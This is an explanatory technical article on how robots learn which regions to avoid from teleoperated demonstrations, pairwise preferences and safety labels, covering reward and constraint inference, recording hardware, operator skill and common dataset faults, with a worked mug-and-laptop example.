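# Teaching robots to avoid regions from teleoperated demonstrations and pairwise preferences

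## What it means to teach a robot to avoid a region

Robot learning, in which machines acquire behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules, includes the problem of how a person can teach a robot where not to go. An arm carrying coffee across a desk should keep clear of the laptop, and a drone inspecting a roof should keep away from the neighbour's windows, even when the shortest path leads past them. The *avoid region* is the set of robot states that a person wants the robot to stay out of, whether or not anyone has written it down. A state covers everything that matters about the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the positions of the arm and the laptop and how full the mug is. The region can therefore depend on more than position. For example, the space above the laptop may belong to it only when the mug is full.

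People can convey such a region by example. In a *teleoperated demonstration*, a person steers the robot remotely through the task while a computer records the motion. In a *pairwise preference*, a person compares two of the robot's motions and says which is better. A learning algorithm uses these data to assign numerical scores to behaviour, and the robot looks for behaviour that scores well. A mistake in the human data can therefore cause a mistake in where the robot goes.

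A robot doesn't need to be taught to avoid a wall or a safety fence, because a programmer can enter the coordinates and a path planner will respect them. Avoidance is harder to specify when the region depends on a judgement that nobody has put into numbers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps prefers the middle lane, and a program that drives well needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence. They reported that in practice engineers adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint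 Inference*, make a similar point about safety rules, noting that collisions and uncomfortable manoeuvres are hard to quantify and that people differ over what they will accept.

The right distance also changes with circumstances. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, describe a kitchen robot that can pass freely over a cold stove but should stay farther away the hotter the stove gets. They asked 12 people to teach a simulated arm how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far to stay from a stove, depending on its heat. For the distance from a person, six wanted roughly the same thing and the other six described five different variants. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each wanted something different. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common such differences are, but a single factory setting would have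 been wrong for many of them.

A person could tell the robot in words what to avoid. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, tried this in simulation, with instructions such as putting a mug on the table while avoiding a particular area of it. The strongest model they tested, π0.5, converts camera images and text into arm motions. Without training on such preferences, it completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a motion preference but scored 24.4% on satisfying the preference. This score averages over several kinds of motion preference, including speed, so it does not isolate avoidance. After training on demonstrations that respected the preferences, the model scored 85.4% in layouts it had trained on and 43.4% in new ones. A planner generated these demonstrations from one human recording per skill, so the result does not show how well ordinary users could teach the same preferences.

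### A mug, a laptop and two routes

For example, a robot arm might have to carry a mug past an open laptop. Route A crosses over the laptop. It is 10 units long, and the mug spends 4 time steps inside the avoid region. Route B goes around the laptop, is 12 units long and never enters the region.

Each route is a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in all or part of one attempt at a task. In symbols, ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where s₀ is the starting state and a₀ is the action the robot takes there. The *policy*, π, is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A *rollout* is a trajectory produced by a policy rather than a person.

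A *feature* is a measured aspect of a trajectory. The example has two, the length of the route and the number of time steps inside the region. A *reward* is a number that scores behaviour, higher being better, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ) = ω₁Φ₁(ξ) + ω₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for the whole trajectory, ω is the list of weights, and the dot means to multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. For the mug, both weights would be negative. Which route scores higher depends on the ratio of the penalty for a step inside the region to the penalty for a unit of length, and the robot has to estimate that ratio from the person's data.

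With a reward of this form, the robot can learn about the region only through the features. If no feature registers the laptop, every choice of weights gives the same score to two motions that differ only in whether they cross it. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features can't express part of the true reward, their method falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest value of that missing part. This bound gives little assurance for an avoid region, where the missing part may be the entire penalty for entering. A *reward model*, a function (often a neural network) that an algorithm fits to human data to predict reward, can work from raw states and so avoid depending on a poor choice of features. However, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) point out in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* that this means searching a much larger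 space and may require a large number of human observations.

A *cost* is a separate number that measures only the violation the designer wants to limit, and a higher cost is worse. If each time step inside the region adds 1, route A has a cost of 4 and route B has a cost of 0, regardless of their lengths.

### What each kind of data asks of a person

To give a demonstration, a person has to operate the robot, which is hard when its arm has many joints. Even a skilled operator may not demonstrate the behavior they want from the robot. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 driving study by Basu and colleagues, which suggested that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that copied these drivers would pass closer to things than they would like. Still, one demonstration provides a lot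 of information because it contains a whole path, including its timing and style.

A comparison requires only judgement. The robot shows two trajectories, and the *labeller*, the person who compares or labels them, picks one. The answer contains at most one bit of information, so a robot that learns from comparisons alone may have to ask many questions. Some questions will also be bad. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car that asks whether its passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which no passenger can tell apart. Comparisons suit avoidance because the two options can differ only in the respect that is in doubt. In *CHOP* (2026), on obstacle avoidance for mobile robots that steer by camera, people compare explicit alternative paths, including the one the robot recorded.

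Labellers can also give a *safety label*, a yes-or-no judgement of whether a single trajectory or state is acceptable. It is cruder than a preference, but it has a use that no number of comparisons can replace, discussed below under budgets.

### Two formulas for fallible people

Nobody demonstrates perfectly, so an algorithm that treats every recording as the best possible motion will learn the slips along with the intentions. The usual remedy is to assume that people produce better trajectories more often than worse ones, without ruling the worse ones out. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a probabilistic approach of this kind. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues use,

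P(ξ | ω) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′))

P(ξ | ω) is the probability that a person whose reward has the weights ω will demonstrate the trajectory ξ. R(ξ) is the reward of that trajectory under those weights, and exp is the exponential function. The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have demonstrated, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality coefficient β is zero or greater. If two trajectories differ in reward by 2, the person is equally likely to demonstrate either at β = 0, about 7.4 times as likely to demonstrate the better one at β = 1, and about 400 times as likely at β = 3. Roboticists call a person modeled this way *noisily rational*. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues instead divide the reward by β, so a larger value means a more random person.

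The choice of β affects where the robot will go. If a person clips the corner of the avoid region by accident, an algorithm with a high β treats the slip as evidence that entering the corner carries little penalty. A low β gives the slip less weight, but also gives less weight to the careful recordings. The algorithm can't determine β from the data alone, because only the product of β and ω enters the formula. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged, so a careful person with mild wishes looks the same as a careless person with strong ones unless the designer restricts the weights. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues restrict them, and then estimate the person's expertise together with the reward. In their simulations, this reduced error measures by about two orders of magnitude on average, compared with inference that started from wrong assumptions about the person.

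For comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a statistics paper of 1952:

P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = exp(R(ξ₁)) / (exp(R(ξ₁)) + exp(R(ξ₂)))

The left side is the probability that the person prefers trajectory ξ₁ to trajectory ξ₂, and R(ξ₁) and R(ξ₂) are their rewards. This is the demonstrator's formula with β set to 1 and the choice limited to two trajectories. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(ξ₁)) shows that the probability depends only on ξ₁'s lead, R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂). A lead of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. For a cost, where lower is better, the lead is C(ξ₂) − C(ξ₁). Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also apply the formula to pairs of single states, and let people answer that the two are equivalent.

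The methods built on these formulas developed over about two decades. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addressed the problem of recovering a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a known reward. The paper also described the problem's central weakness, that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng avoided this weakness by looking for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's, which guarantees performance close to the expert's even if the algorithm never finds the true reward. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues had robots choose which pairs of trajectories to show a person, and Christiano and colleagues trained neural-network reward models on human comparisons and used them for deep reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with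 preferences in Atari games in 2018. Palan and colleagues applied the combination to robots in 2019, and Bıyık and colleagues extended that work with a method that starts from demonstrations and then requests comparisons about whatever the demonstrations left uncertain.

### Three meanings of "avoid"

A person who wants the robot to avoid the laptop may mean that crossing it is bad, but worth it for a large enough gain. In that case, the designer adds a *penalty* to the reward by putting a negative weight on time steps inside the region. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues chose graded scores of this kind over strict boundaries because they wanted finer control. To set the size of the penalty, the robot needs demonstrations or comparisons in which avoiding the region conflicts with something else the person wants. Comparing two routes that both stay clear of the laptop gives no information about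 how large the penalty should be. Even when the penalty is estimated well, a weighted sum will still favor crossing the region if the detour around it is long enough.

Under a *budget*, extra reward cannot buy more violation. The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the robot looks for the policy that will

maximise E(Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)) subject to E(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)) ≤ d

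E is the average over the policy's rollouts, and each sum runs over the time steps t. The functions r and c give the reward and cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The budget d limits the average total cost, not the cost of each run. If the arm takes route A once in every ten runs and route B otherwise, its average cost without discounting is 0.4. This is within a budget of 0.5, even though the mug passes over the laptop on route A.

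Comparisons alone cannot tell the robot whether it is within budget. In their paper on constraint inference, Li and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model, which learns an order, while a budget concerns absolute amounts. Three trajectories with costs of 0, 1 and 2 have the same order as three with costs of 0, 1 and 10, but the first set averages 1 and the second about 3.7, so only the first is within a budget of 2. They argue that real costs often resemble the second set, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. The robot therefore also needs safety labels, which Li and colleagues treat as comparisons between a trajectory and an imaginary one exactly at the limit. This anchors the scale, but labels still don't show how far the unsafe trajectories exceed the limit, which also affects the average.

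The strictest meaning is a *forbidden set*, F, which the robot must never enter. The state sₜ must lie outside F at every time step of every run, not just on average, so the robot can't take route A however long the detour is. Engineers can enforce this with a run-time filter, a program that overrides any action about to lead into F, but they have to know where the boundary of F is, even in places where no demonstrator went. Safe demonstrations only show states outside F, and people will rarely give unsafe ones on purpose. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) fills the gap with trajectories that it infers to be unsafe. It divides the space into cells and looks for a labelling that fits all the trajectories. Every cell on a safe demonstration must be allowed, and at least one cell on each unsafe trajectory must be forbidden. In the mug example, a person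 who cares only about length would take route A if it were allowed, so taking route B implies that some cell on A is forbidden, though the data don't determine which. If the person actually took route B out of habit, the method would infer a forbidden cell where there is none.

### When it is too late to stay out

A robot can be outside the avoid region and already bound to enter it. An arm that moves towards the laptop at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so if it is any closer, it can't stop in time. At half the speed, it needs about 3 centimetres. Control engineers call the region itself the *failure set*, and the larger set of states from which no action guarantees that the robot stays out the *backward reachable tube*. The tube contains the failure set and depends on the robot's brakes, motors and weight, as well as on disturbances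 such as wind.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that an algorithm cannot use safe demonstrations to distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube, the larger set of states from which entering the failure set is certain. Anyone who never enters the failure set also never enters the tube, so experts avoiding either set have exactly the same best policies. The researchers show that an algorithm recovers the tube from such demonstrations. Their proof assumes a perfect solver and an expert who visits every safe state with some probability, which no real demonstrator does, so they also ran a test with a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car had strong steering and speed control, and the other had less than half as much. They trained on about 200 demonstrations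 for each. The learned region was larger for the car with weaker control and resembled the tube that a standard solver computed, with errors that the researchers attributed to gaps in what the demonstrations covered.

A learned region therefore depends partly on the robot used for the demonstrations. According to Qadri and colleagues, a region learned from a very agile robot transfers safely to a slower one if the designer computes the new policy with the slower robot's dynamics. A region learned from a slower robot makes an agile one too cautious, so it avoids states from which it could easily have turned away. They suggest recording demonstrations on several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states common to every learned region, which should come close to the region the person had in mind.

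## Recording teleoperated demonstrations

The region a robot learns to avoid depends on both the robot and the operator's controls. An operator who wants to keep the mug 20 centimetres from the laptop has to steer the robot with a second arm, a handset or a keyboard, and the computer records only the resulting motion.

### A recording session

*TRIP-Bag* (Myers, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) describes a teleoperation kit that fits in a suitcase. It contains two robot arms with seven joints each, two smaller *leader* arms for the operator to hold, and three cameras that measure colour and depth. The robot arms, or *followers*, copy the leaders' joint angles. An expert takes 200 seconds on average to set up the kit. Before each demonstration, the followers move to a fixed ready pose. The operator squeezes both leader grippers for one second to start recording, steers the arms through the task,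 brings the leaders to an end zone and squeezes again to stop. The followers then return to the ready pose.

The cameras deliver 30 images per second, and readings of each joint's position, velocity and motor effort arrive 125 times per second. The software synchronises these streams and saves 50 records per second. Each record pairs an observation (the images and joint readings) with an action (the joint command). Near an obstacle, the commanded position can differ from the measured one. For example, if the forearm is pressing against the laptop, the command may specify a position that the arm can't reach. The log doesn't contain the laptop's position, so an analyst who needs the distance between the laptop and the mug has to work it out from the images or measure it separately.

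The recording rate limits how precisely the data can locate a boundary. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1 centimetre between records if the rate is 50 records per second. At 10 records per second, the rate in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), it would travel 5 centimetres, far enough to cross the corner of a region without being recorded inside it.

Some projects log more. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes an anonymous operator number and the time of collection, which lets an analyst check whether keeping a wide distance is one person's habit. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot datasets, describes one called GazeAct that records where on the screen the operator is looking. Gaze data could help distinguish operators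 who accepted a close pass from those who never saw the laptop.

### What the operator sees and feels

With leader–follower arms, the operator controls every joint and can place the robot's elbow as well as its gripper. The operator can feel when the leader's joints reach their limits, but a simple leader transmits nothing when the follower touches something. The suitcase kit generates a feedback signal when a follower can't keep up with its leader, for instance because it has hit an obstacle. Other systems send the contact force itself back to the operator's hand. The main drawback of leader–follower arms is that a leader usually works with only one type of robot.

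A virtual-reality controller is a handset whose position and orientation the computer tracks. Typically, the robot's gripper copies the handset's movement while the operator holds down a button. Releasing the button stops the robot and lets the operator reposition their hand. The handset controls only the gripper, and software works out the joint angles, so the operator may not notice the robot's elbow swinging over the laptop. The operator can't feel contact unless the designer has added vibration or a similar signal. According to Ye and colleagues, headsets that show a separate image to each eye and track head movement improve depth perception.

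Joysticks, keyboards and the SpaceMouse, a knob that one hand pushes and twists in six directions, usually set the robot's velocity rather than its position. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) notes that keyboard and gamepad users commonly watch a flat screen. A flat screen makes it hard to judge how far the mug is above the laptop. *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou et al., 2026) points out that earlier comparisons of handsets and SpaceMice almost entirely used tasks in which timing and momentum matter little. Those comparisons are therefore a weak guide to recording how a robot should avoid a person walking past.

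In *kinesthetic teaching*, a person pushes the robot arm itself through the task, seeing the workspace directly and feeling any contact. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, compared it with a handset and a SpaceMouse. One person recorded 100 trajectories with each method for each of three tasks. Policies trained on the hand-guided recordings succeeded most often at opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did worse at pressing a sanitiser pump. Hand guiding records where the arm went but not the commands that would send it there, so the computer has to replay the motion and calculate each command as

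aₜ = pₜᵈᵉᵐᵒ − pₜ

where pₜᵈᵉᵐᵒ is the recorded pose of the gripper and pₜ is its pose during the replay. When the pump pushes back, this command is too weak. In a separate study with 12 students, participants needed less practice with hand guiding and found it less mentally demanding, but most would still choose teleoperation for a large dataset. The policy results come from a single demonstrator and 20 test trials per policy, so small differences between methods mean little.

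A person can record demonstrations without a robot by carrying an instrumented handheld gripper through the task. Software later converts the gripper's path into robot motion. This makes it easy to record in ordinary homes, but the data don't include the positions of the robot's elbow or forearm. They can show that the gripper should stay away from the laptop, but not that the rest of the arm should.

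### What to vary and how much to record

If the laptop is always on the left side of the desk, avoiding the laptop and keeping to the right fit the recordings equally well. The laptop's position therefore has to vary independently of the start and the goal. Four laptop positions plus a no-laptop condition, with four starting poses and five repeats of each combination, give 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 recordings. The 20 without a laptop show the operator's habitual route, so if the detour also appears in them, the laptop wasn't the reason for it.

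Current projects vary their scenes mainly so that the robot can do the task in more situations. The surgical project moved its practice tissue around the operating table and changed the direction of the suture. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) randomised settings for the toilet, table and sponge. The surgical project used one operator for every recording to keep the style of motion consistent. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, used four to reduce the influence of any one person. Several operators are usually better for teaching an avoid region, because one operator's habits can't be distinguished from preferences.

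In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık writes that hundreds of demonstrations per task are standard when engineers adapt a large pretrained model, and considers this too slow and costly outside the laboratory. The surgical project recorded 160 demonstrations, and the toilet-cleaning project recorded 250, or nearly 7 hours of motion. *RoboDojo* has 100 for each of 18 tasks. Allshire and colleagues released a much larger dataset of 134,806 recordings, which covers 195 tasks and totals 3,553 hours, with an average of about 690 recordings per task. AgiBot World Beta, from 2025, contains a million trajectories and nearly 3,000 hours. These totals are a poor measure of how well a dataset covers an avoid region. If the laptop blocks the direct route in one recording out of five, 100 recordings provide only 20 examples of going around it.

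### How the interface changes the apparent region

Li and colleagues, in the interface comparison, describe the recorded states and actions as

(s, a) ∼ φ(π_H(s), ρ)

Here π_H is the policy the person has in mind, ρ is the robot's physical response, and φ is the effect of the interface. An algorithm that ignores φ attributes all the recorded motion to the person's wishes.

Delay can make the region look smaller or larger. At 0.5 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds moves the robot 5 centimetres before it responds. An operator who hasn't adjusted to this will turn too late and cut the corner, which suggests that they don't mind being close. An operator who has adjusted may turn early and leave 5 centimetres more than they want. An operator who can't judge the mug's height because of poor depth perception may lift it much higher than necessary, which makes the region look taller. Without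 a sense of touch, the operator may also brush against the laptop and carry on, so the contact looks deliberate in the recording.

Operators also take routes that are easy to steer. Joystick-style controls make straight lines easy, so someone who wants to stay 30 centimetres from the centre of the laptop may go around it in two straight legs instead of a curve. A quarter circle at that distance is 47 centimetres long. The two legs add up to 60 centimetres, and their corner is 42 centimetres from the centre. An algorithm that assumes the operator had full control will infer a larger region or a heavier penalty from the extra length and distance.

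Mechanical limits can look like preferences too. If the leader arm can't reach a corner of the desk, that corner is missing from the recordings, just as it would be if the operator had avoided it. Handset users often have to stop and reset their hand during a large rotation, and if they do this beside the laptop, the pause can look like caution. Some systems predict what the operator is reaching for and help steer, so part of the recorded path comes from the software. Ye and colleagues recommend reporting how much help the operator received.

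### Estimating skill together with preferences

Operators improve quickly, so a dataset that includes their practice runs mixes different levels of skill. Myers and colleagues showed ten novices a three-minute video and gave them ten attempts at each of two tasks. All ten passed toy fruit from one arm to the other and into a basket, many at the first attempt, and they got faster with practice. Cracking a toy egg was harder at first. *Duet* (2026) relied on its most experienced operator, which reduces slips, but that operator may not be the person whose belongings, such as a laptop, are on the desk.

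As mentioned earlier, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues estimate skill and preferences together. Their method starts with a belief b(ω, β) about which combinations of reward weights ω and randomness β are plausible, and updates it after each trajectory ξ:

b′(ω, β) ∝ P(ξ | ω, β) b(ω, β)

The method gives a combination of skill and preferences more probability if it makes the observed driving likely. It can separate carelessness from indifference because careless people make mistakes everywhere. Someone who weaves across an open floor is probably careless near a restricted area too, so their entering it is weaker evidence that they don't mind being there. In simulation, about 5 demonstrations were usually enough to identify a person's skill as high, medium or low, and about 15 to estimate their preferences well.

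The researchers then applied the method to six people who had drawn roads and restricted areas on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot through it. Each person provided only one trajectory. User 08 never entered a restricted area in 176 steps, yet the method assigned zero weight to avoiding these areas and rated this user the least skilled of the six. User 05 violated the restriction six times and received almost the same weights. User 07 also stayed out, and the data were consistent with this user being either a skilled driver who didn't care about the roads or an unskilled one who didn't care about the restricted areas.

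The best routes under the estimated weights all avoided the restricted areas, even though the weight on those areas was zero for users 05 and 08. For these two users, short routes along the preferred roads happened not to cross a restricted area, and the robot could have driven through one on the way to a different destination. The researchers concluded that their method can recover preferences that a user has demonstrated badly. All six users had marked the restricted areas themselves, so the zeros suggest that one trajectory is not enough to learn that a user wants to avoid them.

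### Hand-derived motion compared with teleoperation

A person can also do the task with their own hands while software computes the robot's motion. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations*, Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026) film the person with two cameras, reconstruct the hand's movement and detect when it is holding an object. They convert the movement during each contact into gripper motion, and a motion planner connects these segments.

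They compared the results with teleoperation by handset on 11 tasks, including pouring, cutting and wiping a board. For each task, they took 15 clips of successful robot runs from each method. Ten participants watched pairs of clips side by side, without knowing which method produced each clip, and marked how strongly they preferred one. They were asked to consider whether the robot's behaviour was reasonable, whether the trajectory was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. Participants preferred the hand-derived clip in 69.68% of comparisons, or 80.4% when ties are left out, so they preferred the teleoperated clip in about 17% and rated about 13% as ties.

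This is decent evidence that these ten people thought the hand-derived motion looked better, but it is little evidence about avoidance. The researchers were evaluating their own method, and they showed viewers only successes, although more than one in six replays of the hand-derived motion had failed. Safety was only part of one criterion, and viewers gave a single overall answer. A robot would normally go around a laptop while moving between contacts, and for that part of the task viewers were comparing a person's motion with a motion planner's. The preferred recordings also didn't produce clearly better policies. With three learning algorithms, policies trained on hand-derived motion succeeded in 125, 126 and 135 of 220 trials, against 120, 125 and 131 for teleoperation. Teleoperation did better with all three algorithms when the task was picking up and placing an object.

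### Which recordings to keep

Many teams keep only the recordings in which the task succeeded. *BiDex-100* (2026), a benchmark of simulated two-handed tasks, released 8,080 recordings that had all passed a success check. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), which covers humanoid robots, the simulator ends a recording when the robot meets the success conditions. On the real robot, the operator decides when the task is complete.

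Checking recordings only for task success can leave violations in the dataset. Suppose 90 of 100 recordings end with the mug in the right place, but in 9 of these it crossed the laptop on the way. In 8 of the 10 failures, the operator went around the laptop but spilled the coffee at the end. Keeping only the successes gives a dataset in which one recording in ten crosses the laptop, and discards 8 good examples of avoidance. A team can prevent this by giving each recording two labels, one for whether the task succeeded and one for whether the robot stayed out of the avoid region.

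Keeping labelled failures also helps, because a reward model trained mostly on successes has little basis for scoring a failure. Ye and colleagues cite one release that adds 3,118 labelled policy rollouts, 2,288 of them failures, to 600 teleoperated demonstrations. In the toilet-cleaning project, researchers recorded corrections instead. They trained a policy on the first 200 demonstrations, let the robot run, and had the operator take over when necessary, which produced 50 more recordings. Such recordings cover situations that operators who steer well rarely get into.

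The moment of takeover marks the boundary only roughly. If the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react to a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, the logged point is 15 centimetres past the point that worried them. Bıyık describes earlier methods that penalise every intervention equally, or treat the motion just before an intervention as a violation, and objects that they lose information about how the person corrected the robot.

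A team can also stage violations, for instance by replacing the laptop with a foam block and the coffee with dry beans. Passing the block at 2, 5, 10 and 20 centimetres is more useful than driving straight over it, because people will disagree mostly about the near misses. However, a policy that works from camera images may learn to recognise the foam. A simulator carries no risk of damage and provides exact distances and contacts, but it only approximates real physics. In either case, the team has to mark these recordings as staged, because an algorithm that assumes people mostly demonstrate what they want would otherwise treat them as evidence that passing over the laptop is acceptable.

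### Faults in a finished dataset

Software can find some faults. Ye and colleagues ran four checks on 10,208 hours of robot data, including some from simulation. Sudden jumps in velocity or acceleration affected 0.27% of frames, and extreme values affected 0.04%. In 0.93%, the recorded position or orientation of the hand differed from that calculated from the joint angles by more than 1 centimetre or 2 degrees. In 0.07%, the commands and the measured motion pointed in different directions. Together with basic validity checks, the four checks flagged 1.3% of frames, or 135 hours. The researchers marked these frames instead of deleting them, so later users can apply a different standard.

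Data with few flagged frames may still be too inaccurate to locate an avoid region. Before comparing commands with motion, the software shifts one against the other by up to 15 frames to find the best match. At 30 frames per second, a constant delay of half a second could therefore pass the check, even though an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 centimetres in that time. Reviewers concerned with avoidance should look for further signs.

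| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Delay between command and motion | The joint readings trace the same curve as the commands, several frames later |
| Cameras out of step with the joint log | The gripper closes in the video before or after it closes in the log |
| Contact the operator didn't notice | A joint stops while its command continues, and motor effort rises |
| Obstacle that never moved | The obstacle's position is nearly the same in every recording |
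| Practice runs left in | Times and distances from the obstacle change steadily over an operator's first recordings |
| One operator's habit | Distances from the obstacle differ sharply between operator numbers |
| Steering in straight lines | Long segments run parallel to the controller's axes and meet at sharp corners |
| Failures removed | Every recording ends in success, even for a difficult task |

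A detour that every operator makes because it is easier to steer may show none of these signs. To check for one, the reviewer can ask a few operators to repeat the task by guiding the arm by hand. If they pass closer to the laptop, the extra distance in the original recordings probably came from the controls.

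## What demonstrations reveal about the region and what they leave open

Even a clean recording shows only where the operator went, so an algorithm has to infer which region the operator was avoiding. The main evidence is a shortcut that no operator took. If crossing over the laptop would have saved time in every recording and every operator went around, the space above the laptop is probably off limits. If crossing some other part of the desk had no advantage, the fact that no operator crossed it is only weak evidence that it is off limits.

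How much an absence proves depends on how often people would have gone there if they didn't mind. Suppose a share p of the equally good routes crosses a region, and operators who don't care about the region choose among these routes at random. The chance that n demonstrations all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a demonstrator who is not avoiding the region would enter it with probability p in each demonstration. The probability that n independent demonstrations all miss it is then (1 − p)^n. For ten demonstrations and p = 0.5, this is 0.001, so chance is a poor explanation for the misses. For p = 0.05 it is 0.60, so ten demonstrations would probably all miss the region even if the demonstrator were not avoiding it. Bringing the probability below 0.05 takes 5 demonstrations when p = 0.5 and 59 when p = 0.05.

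The probability that the region is off limits also depends on its prior probability. If one region in ten is off limits, ten demonstrations that miss it raise the probability from 10% to 99% when p = 0.5, but only to 16% when p = 0.05. The formula also treats the demonstrations as independent, but ten recordings by one operator who always swings left are closer to one observation than to ten.

Avoiding a route is stronger evidence when the route was clearly better than the one the person took. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turn this idea into a proof. They take a demonstration and replace H steps of it with other actions. The altered stretch gets the score

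J = Σ γʰ r(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V*(s_H)

where the sum is the reward during the stretch and V*(s_H) is the most reward that anyone could still collect afterwards without breaking the constraint. If J is higher than the score of the person's own actions from the same starting point, the altered stretch must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise the person could have followed it, continued as well as possible and done better than they did. The proof assumes a perfect demonstrator and exact knowledge of the reward and the robot's dynamics. A human operator may leave a better route untaken because they didn't notice it or couldn't steer it.

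### Maximum-likelihood constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), replace the perfect demonstrator with a noisily rational one. Their algorithm starts with a known reward and a list of candidate constraints, such as cells of the workspace. If F is the set of forbidden cells, the probability that a person demonstrates a trajectory ξ that stays out of F is

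P(ξ | F) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(F)

Z(F) is the sum of exp(β R(ξ′)) over every trajectory ξ′ that stays out of F, and a trajectory that enters F has probability zero. Forbidding another cell removes terms from Z(F), which makes each remaining trajectory more probable. The best-fitting F therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

In the mug example, route A crosses the laptop and is 10 units long, and route B goes around it and is 12. Suppose a third route, C, goes around the far side and is 13. If reward is minus the length, β is 1, and all five demonstrations take route B, the probabilities are as follows.

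| Forbidden cells | Route A | Route B | Route C | Probability of five B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.00002 |
| Above the laptop | 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.21 |
| Above the laptop and on the far side | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

There are too many combinations of cells to try them all, so the algorithm adds constraints one at a time. In each round, it considers only the candidates that no demonstration enters and picks the one that people would enter most often under the current model. It stops when another constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold.

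Without the threshold, the algorithm would forbid everywhere nobody went, including the far side of the laptop, where there is nothing to avoid. With five recordings, forbidding the space above the laptop makes the data about 10,000 times more probable, and also forbidding the far side raises the probability by a further factor of less than 5. With 20 recordings, that factor rises to about 500. If the operators chose the near side only because steering was easier there, more recordings of the same kind make the mistaken constraint look better supported.

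The result also depends on how careful the designer assumes people are. At β = 0.1, the five recordings favour the laptop constraint by a factor of only 12.

Slips cause the opposite error. A trajectory that enters F has probability zero, so if the mug clips a corner of the region in a single recording, the algorithm removes that corner from the list of candidates, however many other recordings avoid it. The algorithm can therefore miss part of the region if the dataset was screened only for task success.

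### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

A list of cells becomes impractical for an arm with seven joints. Malik and colleagues, in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), use a neural network ζ instead. It gives each state and action a value between 0, for forbidden, and 1, for allowed, and ζ(ξ) is the product of these values along a trajectory. Training alternates between two steps. First, reinforcement learning finds a policy that collects as much reward as it can while staying where the network currently allows. The algorithm then compares the policy's rollouts with the demonstrations and changes the network's parameters in the direction

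E_demo(∇ log ζ(ξ)) − E_π(∇ log ζ(ξ))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters, E_demo is the average over the demonstrations and E_π is the average over the rollouts. This raises ζ where people went and lowers it where only the policy went. At the start, the network allows everything and the policy carries the mug over the laptop. No demonstration does this, so ζ falls there and the next policy has to find another way. An extra term discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary. Once the policy goes where people go, the two averages cancel and learning stops.

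The policy has to take a forbidden shortcut before the algorithm can learn that it is forbidden. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real desk the robot would have to carry coffee over the laptop. Zhang and colleagues also point out that these methods usually need a lot of computation and data because they train a new policy in every round.

### What these two methods can't identify

Both methods compare what people did with what the model predicts they would do without a constraint. If the model predicts almost no visits to a region, forbidding that region barely changes the model's predictions. For example, if no recorded task brings the arm near a valuable vase on a shelf behind the robot, the demonstrations fit equally well whether or not the space around the vase is forbidden. This gap will matter when somebody gives the robot a new goal that could bring the arm near the vase.

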